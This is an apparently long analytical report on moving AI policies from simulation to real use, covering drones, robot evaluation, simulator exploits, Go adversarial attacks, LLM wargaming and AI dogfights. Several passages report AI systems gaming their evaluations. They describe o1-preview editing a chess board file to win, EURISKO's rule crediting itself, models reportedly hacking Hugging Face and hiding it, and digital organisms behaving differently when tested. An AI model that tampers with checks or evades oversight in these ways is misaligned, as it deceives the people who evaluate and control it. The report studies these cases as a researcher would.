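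In the time trial, a failed run did not hurt a team's score, because each team had 15 minutes and only its fastest time counted. Failure mattered more in the fourth event, where four autonomous drones flew at once. MonoRace flew more than twice as fast as the slowest drones but came third, as it had no way to avoid collisions. The presence of other drones was enough to keep it from winning, even though they were racing it and not trying to bring it down.

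Human pilots are still faster than robots in some settings. *On Your Own* (2025), from a research centre in Abu Dhabi, reports a contest in an arena without tracking equipment, where the human's best lap took 5.04 seconds and the robot's took 5.60. An American competition has similar rules to the one in Abu Dhabi. The drones are identical, and each has one camera and no GPS or human pilot. *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*, by Brejlová, describes a Czech team that reached the American competition's top ten from a field of thousands.

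### An interceptor with and without its camera

Van Hamersveld and colleagues built an interceptor that has to catch another aircraft, which moves, unlike a race course. Their first flights at a Dutch airfield were difficult, and an attempt could fail either because the policy flew badly or because the detector lost the target. To separate the two causes, they removed the detector and had the real interceptor chase a simulated aircraft with a 1.7-metre wingspan. A program calculated where the simulated aircraft would appear in the camera image and passed the result to the tracking software as if it were a real detection.

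| Target | Attempts | Interceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary, stationary | 6 | 5 |
| Imaginary, moving | 8 | 4 |
| Real aircraft | 6 | 3 |

The success rate fell when the imaginary target began to move, in flights that did not yet use the detector. Two of the four failures were misses by 5.6 and 7.3 metres. In the other two the interceptor steered away, probably because the tracking software estimated a range and position for the target far outside anything in training. Restoring the detector did not lower the rate further, but six or eight flights are too few to estimate the true rates precisely. In the last two rows, they could lie almost anywhere between 20 and 80 percent.

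On the first attempt against a real aircraft, the detector locked on to a bird or another plane, and the policy flew normally but pursued the wrong object. Training had included missed, late and inaccurate detections but no false ones, and decoys work by causing false detections.

Even the three successes need careful interpretation. In simulation, an interception meant coming within 3 metres. In the real flights, the pilots took back control to prevent a crash. The target's flight recorder failed 17 seconds after launch, so the team estimated distances from video stills: 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres. In the last two flights, the interceptor probably came closer just after the still. The target was also slow. The team assumed it flew at 15 metres a second (54 kilometres an hour) when reconstructing its path. The Shahed-type strike drones that motivated the research fly at more than 250 kilometres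 an hour, well above the interceptor's top speed of about 144.

The most encouraging finding was that the policy intercepted real aircraft despite a bug in its training simulator that had made turning about twice as hard as it should have been. The team discovered the bug after the flights, and the policy's simulated performance dropped only slightly once they fixed it. This is a good example of a large reality gap with a small performance gap. It helps that the error made the task harder, since a bug that made turning too easy could have taught the policy manoeuvres that the real aircraft cannot fly.

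Small mismatches in the policy's inputs, which the team discovered by flying, caused bigger problems. Early flights fed the policy 10 to 20 updates a second, although it had trained on 40 to 50, and correcting this was one of the keys to success. An earlier version of the policy also received the time since the start of the engagement. This number stayed small in simulation, but in flight the program ran continuously and the number grew far beyond its training range, which made the policy behave unpredictably.

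Van Hamersveld and colleagues trained more than 120 policies, with varying success in simulation, and report only the one that intercepted targets in flight. Their study shows that a simulator can produce a policy that works in flight, but not how often policies that work in simulation will do so. They also did not fly the two conventional guidance methods that the policy generally beat in simulation, so that ranking remains untested in flight. One of those methods did better than the policy against the fastest simulated targets, intercepting 92 percent of them compared with the policy's 70 percent.

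### Whether simulation can replace real evaluation

Simulation can be used to design a policy or to judge one. Judging matters more for operational concepts, because a staff with fifty candidate concepts and few real trials needs to know which to try first. Robot researchers face the same shortage. They now test general-purpose policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, both in simulation and on real robots and compare the scores.

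Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. If policy $i$ succeeds at a rate $x_i$ in simulation and $y_i$ in reality, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages. A value of 1 means a perfect rising line and 0 means no linear relation. The line need not pass through equal scores. Simulated rates of 20, 30 and 40 percent against real ones of 50, 70 and 90 give a correlation of exactly 1, even though every simulated figure is less than half the real one. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the policies' ranks instead of their scores.

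A high correlation can hide a wrong choice at the top. Suppose three policies succeed 80, 60 and 30 percent of the time in reality and 50, 55 and 20 percent in simulation. The correlation is 0.86, but the simulator picks the wrong winner. Mean maximum rank violation catches this. For each policy, it takes the largest real difference between that policy and any other that the simulator places on the wrong side of it, then averages over all $N$ policies:

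$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\; |y_i-y_j|\cdot v_{ij}$$

Here $v_{ij}$ is 1 if the simulator puts $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. In the example, the first two policies each contribute 0.2 and the third contributes nothing, which gives 0.13. A simulator that never reverses a pair scores 0.

*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) evaluates robot policies in a simulator that has no programmed physics. The simulator is a world model, a neural network that predicts what a scene will look like after an action, trained on a large collection of real robot recordings. Each test begins with the first camera images from a real trial. The policy chooses an action, the world model generates the next images, the policy reacts to those, and so on for 30 seconds. A language model that can read images then scores the video from 0 to 5. Across eight policies and 4,186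 generated videos, the scores correlated with the real-world leaderboard at 0.989 (Pearson) and 0.970 (Spearman). The evaluation took 100 hours on one high-end AI chip.

That agreement is very close, and with eight policies it is unlikely to be luck. Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to show a spacecraft, a mine and other places where real tests are impractical. No robot had been tried in a spacecraft, so they compared the scores from these scenes with the same leaderboard of ordinary trials, and found a correlation of 0.970. This shows that changing the scenery hardly affected the world model's ranking, but not that the ranking would hold in a real mine. They also describe long tasks with sustained contact as an unsolved weakness of such models.

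Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026), in *DREAM*, rebuilt one robot's workspace in simulation from a short video. The simulator ranked three policies correctly on both tasks tested, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. Simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low, but this did not affect the ranking. However, three policies are very few, and a random ordering would be correct one time in six on a given task. The team also included one of the three partly to widen the range of performance, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

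Sato and colleagues then used the simulator to generate training examples. On the simpler task, the better of two policies succeeded in 14 of 15 real trials after training on 1,000 generated examples, compared with 13 of 15 after training on 100 examples that a person had demonstrated on the robot. On the harder task, the weaker policy succeeded in only one of 15 trials after training on generated examples, compared with four after training on human demonstrations.

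*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) reports a broader comparison with less favourable results. It tested five policies in three established simulators and in 1,115 real trials, with changes to the lighting, layout, instructions and objects. The average Pearson correlations between simulated and real results were 0.40, 0.73 and 0.79, and all three simulators ranked some pairs of policies in the opposite order to the real trials. Under visual changes, one simulator had a Spearman correlation of zero, so its ranking of the policies did not track the real one. Fine-tuning the policies on a little data from the best simulator raised that simulator's correlation from 0.79 to 0.88, but too much fine-tuning made the policies fit fixed movements and obscured how well they coped with change.

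These findings are consistent with the higher figures. RoboWorld was trained on recordings of the type of robot it was evaluating, and DREAM copied the specific table the real robot used. The better simulators contained more real-world information about the test conditions.

None of the policies in these comparisons was trained in the simulator that first ranked it. An AI system searching for operational concepts would learn in the same simulator that ranks them, and would tend to find concepts that the simulator overrates. A high correlation between simulated and real performance among existing policies therefore gives less assurance about a policy found through such a search.

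### Learned simulators that overstate success

World models often predict success for actions that fail, and a search could exploit this fault. Most of their training recordings show robots doing a task properly, so a network trained on few examples of a cup slipping may predict that the gripper still holds it. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured this by altering successful recorded actions to induce failure, for example by weakening the grip or letting go too early. They executed each altered sequence to see whether it failed, then asked the world model for its prediction. On one suite of simulated tasks, the model gave passing scores to 80 percent of 484 confirmed failures and was no better than chance at telling success from failure.

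Retraining the model on the spoiled sequences, including those that still succeeded, cut the share of failures it mistook for successes from 80 percent to an average of 38 percent. On a physical robot arm, a similar measure fell from 90 percent to 33 percent. However, the retrained model also mistook 38 percent of genuine successes for failures, up from 31 percent. A model that accepts few failures isn't necessarily accurate. On another suite, the model accepted only 2.5 percent of failures, but it also rejected nearly every success.

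With the amount of data held equal, a model trained on deliberately spoiled sequences separated success from failure about nine times as well as one trained on failures that the policy had produced on its own. A spoiled sequence starts from the same situation as a successful one, so comparing the two shows what difference the action made. Researchers can produce hundreds of such pairs with robots, but military history contains almost none, because no army has refought a battle from the same starting position with one order changed.

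*GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that overstatement can also damage rankings. When checked against a conventional simulator rather than a real robot, two ordinary world models exaggerated success most for the weakest policies, which narrowed the apparent differences between good and bad ones. Liu and colleagues improved their own world model by training it to match the consequences of recorded actions as well as the look of the video. They then trained a policy inside this model and tested it on a real robot, with 50 trials on each of four tasks. Average success rose by 20 percentage points, compared with 8 points for a policy trained in the same world model before the improvement.

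A search inside a learned simulator can therefore produce real gains. But the world model was trained on 80 recordings of the real robot and was not updated as the policy improved. Liu and colleagues point out that a policy may reach situations the recordings do not cover, where nothing ensures that the model's predictions are accurate.

### Conditions behind the successes

The successful transfers relied on physics that engineers already know. The equations for the interceptor's flight come from textbooks and only the coefficients were in doubt, so randomizing them by 30 percent had a fair chance of including the true values. There is no equation as well established for how a battalion behaves after losing its commander.

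The tasks are also short. A typical simulated interception took six seconds, and a RoboWorld test takes 30. Even so, the interceptor issues 50 commands a second, so it makes about 300 decisions in six seconds, far more than would be safe under the worst-case bounds. The robots do better than those bounds because they see the result of each action almost at once and correct for it before the error can grow. Feedback in a campaign is much slower, and some decisions, such as where to land an army, are hard to correct afterwards.

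Repeated, inexpensive real-world trials closed much of the remaining gap. Flying the interceptor exposed its wrong update rate and runaway clock, and any team that can crash an inexpensive drone and launch another will find such faults within days. All the systems also used some real measurements, whether from three calibration flights, 80 recorded robot runs or a short video of a table. An army could collect a similar amount of data for a new drone or jammer without much trouble, but recording even one attack by several brigades would require a major exercise.

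None of these experiments included an opponent who wanted to defeat the policy and had time to study it. (AI-flown fighter aircraft have faced human pilots, and a later section covers them.) The slot in Wu's tests stood still or was moved by hand. The closest to an enemy was the pilot who steered the interceptor's target and had orders to dodge. An enemy could also exploit how the interceptor judges distance. It assumes a wingspan of 1.7 metres, so a decoy half that size would appear to be twice as far away as it was. Odd-sized detections did not throw the interceptor off course in the tests, but they were accidental, and nobody was trying to find out what would throw it off course.

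## Strategies that exploited a simulator or a simulated opponent

A search can exploit mistakes in a simulator's physics or rules, or in the simulated opponent, which may overlook a move that a real opponent would find. Researchers have usually fixed bad physics once they noticed it, but have had much less success with flawed opponents.

### Creatures and aircraft in faulty physics

In 1997 Robert Feldt used digital evolution to design software that brakes aircraft landing on a carrier. In this method, a computer scores a population of candidate programs, keeps the best, copies them with random changes and repeats. Feldt expected to wait many generations, but programs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. These programs braked so hard that the force became too large a number for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator scored a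 catastrophic landing as a perfectly gentle one.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes this story and 31 others. They were picked as the most striking of 90 submissions, so the collection shows that many different simulators have such flaws but not how often a search finds them. In another story, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures that could swim. His simulator calculated motion in small time steps, which worked well for ordinary movement but let errors build up in fast movement. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts and swam very fast using the energy these errors created.

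Adding an opponent does not prevent this kind of exploit. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) describes an OpenAI experiment in which teams of simulated hiders and seekers trained against each other at hide-and-seek. After about 25 million games the hiders were building shelters, and after another 75 million the seekers were using ramps to get in. Later the seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter, because the simulator let them move themselves even when they were off the ground. The hiders responded by locking the boxes in place first, a precaution that would be pointless against real people.

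The same thing could happen in a combat simulator that wrongly lets trucks cross a swamp. One AI planner would learn to attack through the swamp, and the opposing planner would learn to defend it. The resulting battles might look hard-fought and sensible to anyone who didn't know the terrain.

Strange strategies are not always exploits. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers on real two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light. Many of the robots spun their way there instead of steering. Spinning looked wasteful, but it kept working at high motor speeds and coped better with differences between individual robots than the textbook solution did. A strategy that looks odd should therefore be checked before anyone rejects it.

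### EURISKO and the Traveller fleets

The best-known case of a computer finding a better way to fight comes from Traveller, a science-fiction wargame. Tournament players each designed a fleet on a budget of one trillion imaginary credits, weighing about fifty factors for every ship. In July 1981, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford who had never played before, entered the national championship with a fleet designed largely by his program EURISKO and won easily.

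*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes how the program worked. Lenat gave it descriptions of 146 concepts from the game, such as acceleration and beam lasers, each with a number rating its worth. EURISKO designed fleets, simulated battles between them, analysed the results and adjusted the designs and ratings. The rating for energy guns, for example, fell from 500 to 100 because ships could easily carry enough armour to stop them. The program ran about 10,000 battles over several weeks. Lenat checked on it each morning to encourage good ideas and remove mistakes, and he later credited the win about 60 percent to himself and 40 percent to EURISKO.

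Most of the other players brought about twenty agile, lightly armoured ships, each built around one enormous gun. Most of EURISKO's 96 ships were slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. According to *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, a listing that a player called collins355 posted on a gaming forum, 75 of the 96 belonged to a single class of missile ship built inside a planetoid. In the first battle, EURISKO's fleet lost 50 ships in four rounds of fire but destroyed 19 of the enemy's 20 and still had 46 left. Most opponents surrendered within minutes.

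The fleet also included a tiny unarmed ship so agile that no reasonable enemy could hit it. EURISKO found the idea when a lifeboat survived round after round of a simulated battle in which every other ship was lost. It then designed another ship just to destroy enemy lifeboats.

Much of this success depended on oddities in the rules. *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982), a draft by someone who ran some of the tournaments, lists the problems exposed by the first year's play. Missiles weighed nothing and launchers could reload without limit, which strongly favored a slow fleet of missile ships. The enormous guns were a poor buy because they lost power after a few hits. Some small ships were statistically impossible to hit. Some designers bought a single battery of many different weapons they never intended to fire because, under the rules, hits wore down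 a lone battery gradually instead of destroying it.

Housman proposed giving missiles weight, limiting ammunition and making a dice roll of 12 always hit a fighter. The unhittable lifeboat therefore clearly exploited a loophole in how the rules represented combat, and the missile fleet did so at least partly. The preference for many sturdy ships over a few expensive ones is more plausible as a claim about combat, since numbers are also an advantage under Lanchester's equations. But there are no real space battles to check it against, so the tournament showed only that it worked under those rules. EURISKO deserves credit for finding designs that the rules favored when most players had not, although a similar but less extreme fleet came second.

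The organisers changed the rules considerably for 1982 and published the final version only about a week before the tournament. EURISKO won again. A player called Spinward Flow believes the second fleet was fast and unarmoured, almost the opposite of the first. If that is right, the 1981 concept no longer worked under the new rules, but EURISKO's method could still find one that did. The organisers told Lenat they would end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time, and he withdrew.

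EURISKO had two advantages that a military planner would lack. Its simulated battles used the same rules as the tournament, so there was no reality gap, and Lenat received the new rules when they changed, whereas an enemy doesn't announce its new tactics in advance. Lenat also reports in *EURISKO* that the Traveller rules were a small enough world that the program eventually ran out of things to try. According to LessWrong, an online forum, nobody released the program's code or technical specifications until after Lenat died in 2023, so outsiders could not check how much of the work it did.

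EURISKO also exploited its own scoring system. Lenat noticed that one newly created rule kept rising in worth although it did nothing useful. The rule searched for the most valuable new concepts and listed itself as their creator.

### Current AI agents

Modern AI agents can access far more of the software around them. In early 2025, the nonprofit Palisade Research asked several language models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine much stronger than any human player. OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes edited the file that stored the board to give itself a winning position, and Stockfish resigned.

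*CheatBench* (2026), a set of tests for this kind of behaviour, includes thirty hard chess puzzles and twenty Go positions. The agent has an hour and six resets to win from a favourable position against a top engine. The test describes this opponent as another AI model's agent. The agent can make moves, take notes, open files and send requests to other software. The instructions don't forbid help from a chess engine, though the tournament is plainly meant to measure the agent's own play. An agent could defeat the purpose of the test without breaking a stated rule, much as Traveller players did with their lone batteries.

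Some agents have acted outside the test itself. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, cites a case in which OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone directing them to. She presents it as an example of models that, when given an impossible task, break out of their constraints and hide what they did.

An AI planner with access to a combat simulator's files could raise its score in the same way. A fairly simple check for tampering is to rerun the finished plan in a clean copy of the simulator that the planner could never access. This would have caught the chess cheating but not the weightless missiles, because a clean copy contains the same bad rule.

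### Go programs and the players they never met

A computer can apply the rules of Go perfectly, so a training game can differ from a real one only in the opponent. KataGo, the strongest public Go program, learned by self-play, training against copies of itself, and is far better than any human. Yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs that beat KataGo almost every time but lose to human amateurs.

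In a method called victim-play, an adversary starts with no skill and plays many games against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When an ordinary program looks ahead, it models its opponent as choosing moves the same way it does. The adversary instead uses KataGo's own neural network to predict KataGo's replies. Because a beginner would lose every game to the full program, training starts with early, weak versions of KataGo and moves on to stronger ones. The attacker has no access to the network's internal settings but can give it any position and see its output.

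The first adversary won by getting KataGo to end the game too soon. Go ends when both players pass, and under the rules KataGo used, territory that still contains enemy stones doesn't count. The adversary left a few hopeless stones in KataGo's territory and kept a small corner with no enemy stones in it. When KataGo passed as if it had won, the adversary passed too and won on points. The adversary was trained with 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead.

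Wang and colleagues then added a rule that barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then trained a second adversary against the repaired program, and it learned a quite different strategy. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which KataGo misjudges as safe, and then captures the whole ring. Training the second adversary took about 14 percent as much compute as training KataGo.

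| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Won by the ring adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None (repaired version) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 (repaired version) | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million (original version) | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million (original version) | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is much stronger than the best humans when it examines 4,096 positions per move, and examining 10 million takes over an hour per move on good home hardware. Searching more positions helps, but KataGo still lost most of the games. Its estimates also gave no useful warning. It typically put its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game, and often lowered that estimate only one move before it lost the ring.

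Go players can't all be ranked in a single order of skill, because the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the amateur and the amateur beats the adversary. Self-play explores such cycles poorly, since a program that plays only versions of itself gets little practice against strategies that none of them would use. An operational concept developed by self-play could likewise beat every opponent in the simulator and then lose to an enemy whose methods the simulator would have rated as incompetent.

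The attacking program had to practise against copies of KataGo, from early versions up to the one it was meant to beat, which took more than 2,000 days of computing on a single high-end chip. An enemy meeting an operational concept for the first time has no such copies. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before them. A military concept with a similar flaw could perhaps win a short war before anyone found the flaw.

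But once someone has found such a flaw, other people can easily learn to exploit it, and the same attack can work on other systems. One of the paper's authors, a Go expert, learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time without a computer's help. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would normally be virtually certain to win. The adversary also won 6.1 and 3.5 percent of its games against two other superhuman programs that it had never trained against. An army that relies on a weakness staying undiscovered is therefore taking a risk that grows with the time the enemy has to study it.

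### Attempts to repair the Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with the ring attack under way as the starting point for 0.08 percent of its self-play games. The original adversary soon stopped winning against versions of KataGo that looked ahead even a little. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, using about half as much computing as its original training had, and it won 47 percent of games against an updated KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move.

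Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after much more training, along with two others, and new adversaries beat all three. In the second defence, an adversary looked for a new attack in each of nine rounds, and KataGo then trained against it. The third replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, a design that handles distant parts of the board differently, in case the old design caused the weakness.

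| Defence | Positions examined per move | New adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race, fresh adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race, fresh adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine-round arms race, final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91 percent came from an entirely new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then forbid it to recapture. Nearly all the other attacks were variations on the ring, differing in its size, its position and what lay inside it. A human who understands one variation can handle the others about as easily, but training KataGo on one did not reliably prepare it for the others.

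The arms race increased the compute needed for a successful attack but did not make attacks impossible. Each new version of KataGo could usually beat every earlier adversary. The fresh adversary, which used less than 5 percent as much compute as the defended program, hardly ever won once KataGo examined 4,096 positions. The final adversary did much better against deep search, but it used 26 percent as much compute as the defended program.

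Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness, since changing the network did not remove it. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a hybrid of the two network designs lost far less often to the ring attack, which had succeeded 70 percent of the time against the older design. That result is for an existing attack, however, and Tseng and colleagues describe the hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable.

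Training against a varied population of opponents is a more promising remedy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several such methods in a two-player game, including league training, which keeps a pool of different opponents, and policy-space response oracles, which repeatedly adds a strategy trained to beat the current pool. Policies from these methods were generally harder to exploit than one trained without a learning opponent. But when the researchers froze each policy and trained a new opponent solely to beat it, the new opponent eventually won more than half the time.

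### Language models as simulated adversaries

A wargame needs an opponent who makes human decisions, and experts on foreign armed forces are scarce. Language models are an appealing substitute because they are trained on a great deal of history and strategy and can play for hours without a break. Using one as the opponent in a search for operational concepts makes sense only if it behaves somewhat like the real enemy.

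*Leveraging Large Language Models for Enhanced Wargaming in Multi-Domain Operations*, by Weller, Meltschack and Schwindling, describes a wargame at the German armed forces' planning office. A human defended the Baltic states for ten rounds against an aggressor played by GPT-3.5, which chose three action cards per round. The model's play was simplistic, and it often preferred military action when the situation or its instructions called for something subtler. Weller and colleagues point out that the game's scoring and limited set of cards may have encouraged this. GPT-3.5 is also very old by now, so its poor play is weak evidence of what current models could do.

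In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues made a more systematic comparison, in which 214 national-security experts and several OpenAI models played the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. Their decisions were broadly similar, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices depended on which model played and how the researchers set up the discussion. When a model simulated a whole team, the team's members agreed far too easily. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the result. This is a serious fault in a simulated enemy, because the enemy leader's character may be what a planner wants to vary.

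Newer models reason about strategy much better, but it is unclear whether they behave more realistically. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of them. No real crisis between nuclear powers has led to the use of nuclear weapons, though there have been few such crises and Payne's scenarios were deliberately severe.

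*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports a very different result. In its game, two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, had a border dispute, and the AI players set their own aims. The players avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. When Red was finally instructed to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

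League and Dawson ran each version of the experiment only a few times. Their setup also differed from Payne's in at least two ways. His games specified goals and offered a menu of moves, while theirs at first let players choose their own goals and describe any move they liked. They say they can't tell which difference mattered. Other analysts blame the models' training texts for escalation, because those texts contain much more about deterrence and coercion than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson's runs can't rule that out, but they suggest that one instruction can make a cautious opponent reckless.

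For developing operational concepts, this sensitivity to instructions is a bigger problem than aggression. A search would optimise against whatever enemy the instructions happened to produce. It would favour striking first if Red always escalates, and bluffing if Red always backs down. Comparing the model with human experts would catch some errors, but the experts are also only stand-ins for a foreign leadership. League and Dawson note that wargames push human players towards action more than reality does.

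Cohen doubts that language models will ever replace expert players in matrix games, a kind of wargame in which players argue for their moves. She argues that models hold no personal grudges, don't forget things as people do, and treat a game as a problem to solve rather than a test of survival. She offers no experiment to support this, and a designer could imitate some of these human traits, for example by withholding information from the model to simulate forgetting. Weller and colleagues see some value in an opponent that doesn't think like the planner, since people cannot list the ideas that would never occur to them. It would be sensible to test a concept against hundreds of model opponents, each given different instructions, and discard it if it beats only a few. This would reveal fragile concepts, but passing the test would not show that a concept works against the actual enemy.

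### When patching works

A few repairs have often been enough to fix exploits like these. After Sims corrected his simulator, his creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. The exploitation theorem implies that any simulator that ranks strategies imperfectly will still rank some of them wrongly, but those strategies need not be important.

Other repairs exposed further flaws. William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using a model of the forces between atoms that the physicists had checked thoroughly. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched the model to forbid this, but the next search produced a result that violated a different physical law. They then gave up on the collaboration.

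Both teams could see that something was wrong because everybody knows that atoms do not sit on top of one another. Nobody knows as surely what a good new operational concept looks like. EURISKO's fleet seemed absurd to experienced players, yet it was the best in the competition. An army that rejected every odd concept would lose the discoveries it wanted, but if it accepted them all, it would adopt some that worked only because of simulator errors, such as missiles that weigh nothing.

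The breadth of a patch also matters. The rule against passing too early removed that trick from Go completely, whereas practice positions dealt mainly with the kinds of ring they contained. An attack that can vary in four ways, with five possibilities for each, has 625 versions. A general rule can block all of them at once, but a defence that learns them one at a time has to find most of them before the enemy finds one that works. This search takes most of the computing, and the defender has to repeat it for every version. In the Go arms race, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender.

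Patching can therefore succeed even when some exploits remain, if finding the next one takes more time or money than the enemy has. Patching can often bring simulated physics to that point, because an army can measure and correct it. A patched simulated opponent is harder to trust, because the real enemy keeps looking for moves that the simulator lacks.

Another case collected by Lehman and colleagues suggests that checking has to happen in the environment where a system operates. Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. Whenever one mutated, he measured its reproduction rate in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing during it. When he made the test's inputs resemble those of the normal environment, they evolved to use their faster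 methods only some of the time, so many still passed. He finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test and tracking how fast each line of organisms reproduced in the environment where it lived.

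## Military trials of AI pilots and AI planners

Air combat is the clearest military case of AI moving beyond simulation, because a single American programme took it from the simulator to a real fighter jet in less than three years. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, began that programme, Air Combat Evolution, in 2019. It chose the dogfight, a close fight between aircraft within sight of each other, as its test problem. Trials of AI planners, by contrast, have mostly taken place indoors.

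### AlphaDogfight

In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, eight teams built AI agents to fly simulated F-16s. At the final event, in August 2020, an agent called Falco won all five fights against a human pilot, call sign Banger. Banger had flown the F-16 for more than 2,000 hours and had graduated from the Air Force's course for weapons instructors. According to *DARPA*, Aviation Week's report on the contest, a small company called Heron Systems had trained Falco for about five weeks through billions of dogfights against a league of 102 agents.

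Lockheed Martin's agent came second in the tournament and beat a graduate of the instructor course 5–0, so Falco's result was probably not a fluke. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes that agent and the simulator. The flight model was open-source software that engineers generally consider very accurate, but the simulated sensors and gun were much less realistic.

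The simulator gave each agent the exact position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, with no sensor noise. Banger had to find his opponent through a virtual-reality headset. Neither side had a gun in the usual sense. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a cone two degrees wide that extended from its nose, at a distance of 500 to 3,000 feet (about 150 to 900 metres). At a distance of $d$ feet, the damage per second was

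$$D = \frac{3000-d}{2500}$$

which gives 0.5 at 1,750 feet and 1 at 500 feet. Real shells take time to arrive, scatter on the way and run out, but the cone worked instantly and without limit. Even at 3,000 feet it was only about 105 feet across, so the rule rewarded very steady aim, which is easier for a computer with exact data than for a person. Heron's lead developer credited many of the wins over Lockheed's agent to this. Both aircraft would point at each other and do damage, but Falco kept its target inside the cone for more of each second.

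The simulation also left out the safety rules for practice fights. In training, pilots must stay at least 500 feet apart and may not fire from nearly head-on, because gunshots are limited to an angle of 135 degrees. Both aircraft routinely broke these rules. Banger said that years of obeying them had made him uncomfortable with such shots, and that Falco exploited this. The rules would not apply in a real war, where the same habit could hurt a pilot, so this part of Falco's advantage was not purely an artefact of the simulation. But risking a collision is much less dangerous in a simulator.

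Some of the simplifications helped the human. Banger sat in a chair and felt none of the g-forces of a tight turn. He could also change tactics between fights, while the rules barred the agents from learning during the event. In the last fight he tried to drag Falco down towards the minimum altitude, below which an aircraft lost automatically. Heron's earlier agents had flown below that altitude in almost half of their defensive fights, but the company had since fixed this through training. The match took about ten minutes, which left Banger little time to look for another weakness.

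Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the programme, wondered whether the agents were "latching onto some weird digital artifact". According to The Next Web, he also said that modelling and simulation is "doomed to succeed". He did not identify any artefact, and the simulated fights could not show whether the agents were exploiting one, because an agent could win either that way or by flying better.

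### The X-62A

In December 2022, AI agents from four organisations flew the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 flight tests in the first half of that month. The opponents and weapons were simulated. In DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), programme manager Ryan Hefron reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". He gave no figures, so outsiders cannot calculate the gap between simulated and live performance.

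The programme made 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. According to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily and sometimes uploaded new software while the jet was in the air. The line count doesn't distinguish repairs of faults found in flight from the addition of new abilities. Either way, between the simulator and success in the air, the agents went through repeated real trials and quick corrections, as the successful racing drones and interceptors did.

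In September 2023, an AI flew the X-62A in dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose engagements in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights.

The Air Force has not published who won the dogfights. Hefron told reporters that the question missed the nuance of the tests, which were meant to show that agents could fly safely in air combat (Defense One, 2024). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* adds that he cited classification. Both reasons may be true, but there is still no public result from real flights to compare with the 5–0 result from 2020. The flights are good evidence that a learned policy can control a fighter close to another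 aircraft without breaking the rules, but very weak evidence about whether it would beat a good pilot.

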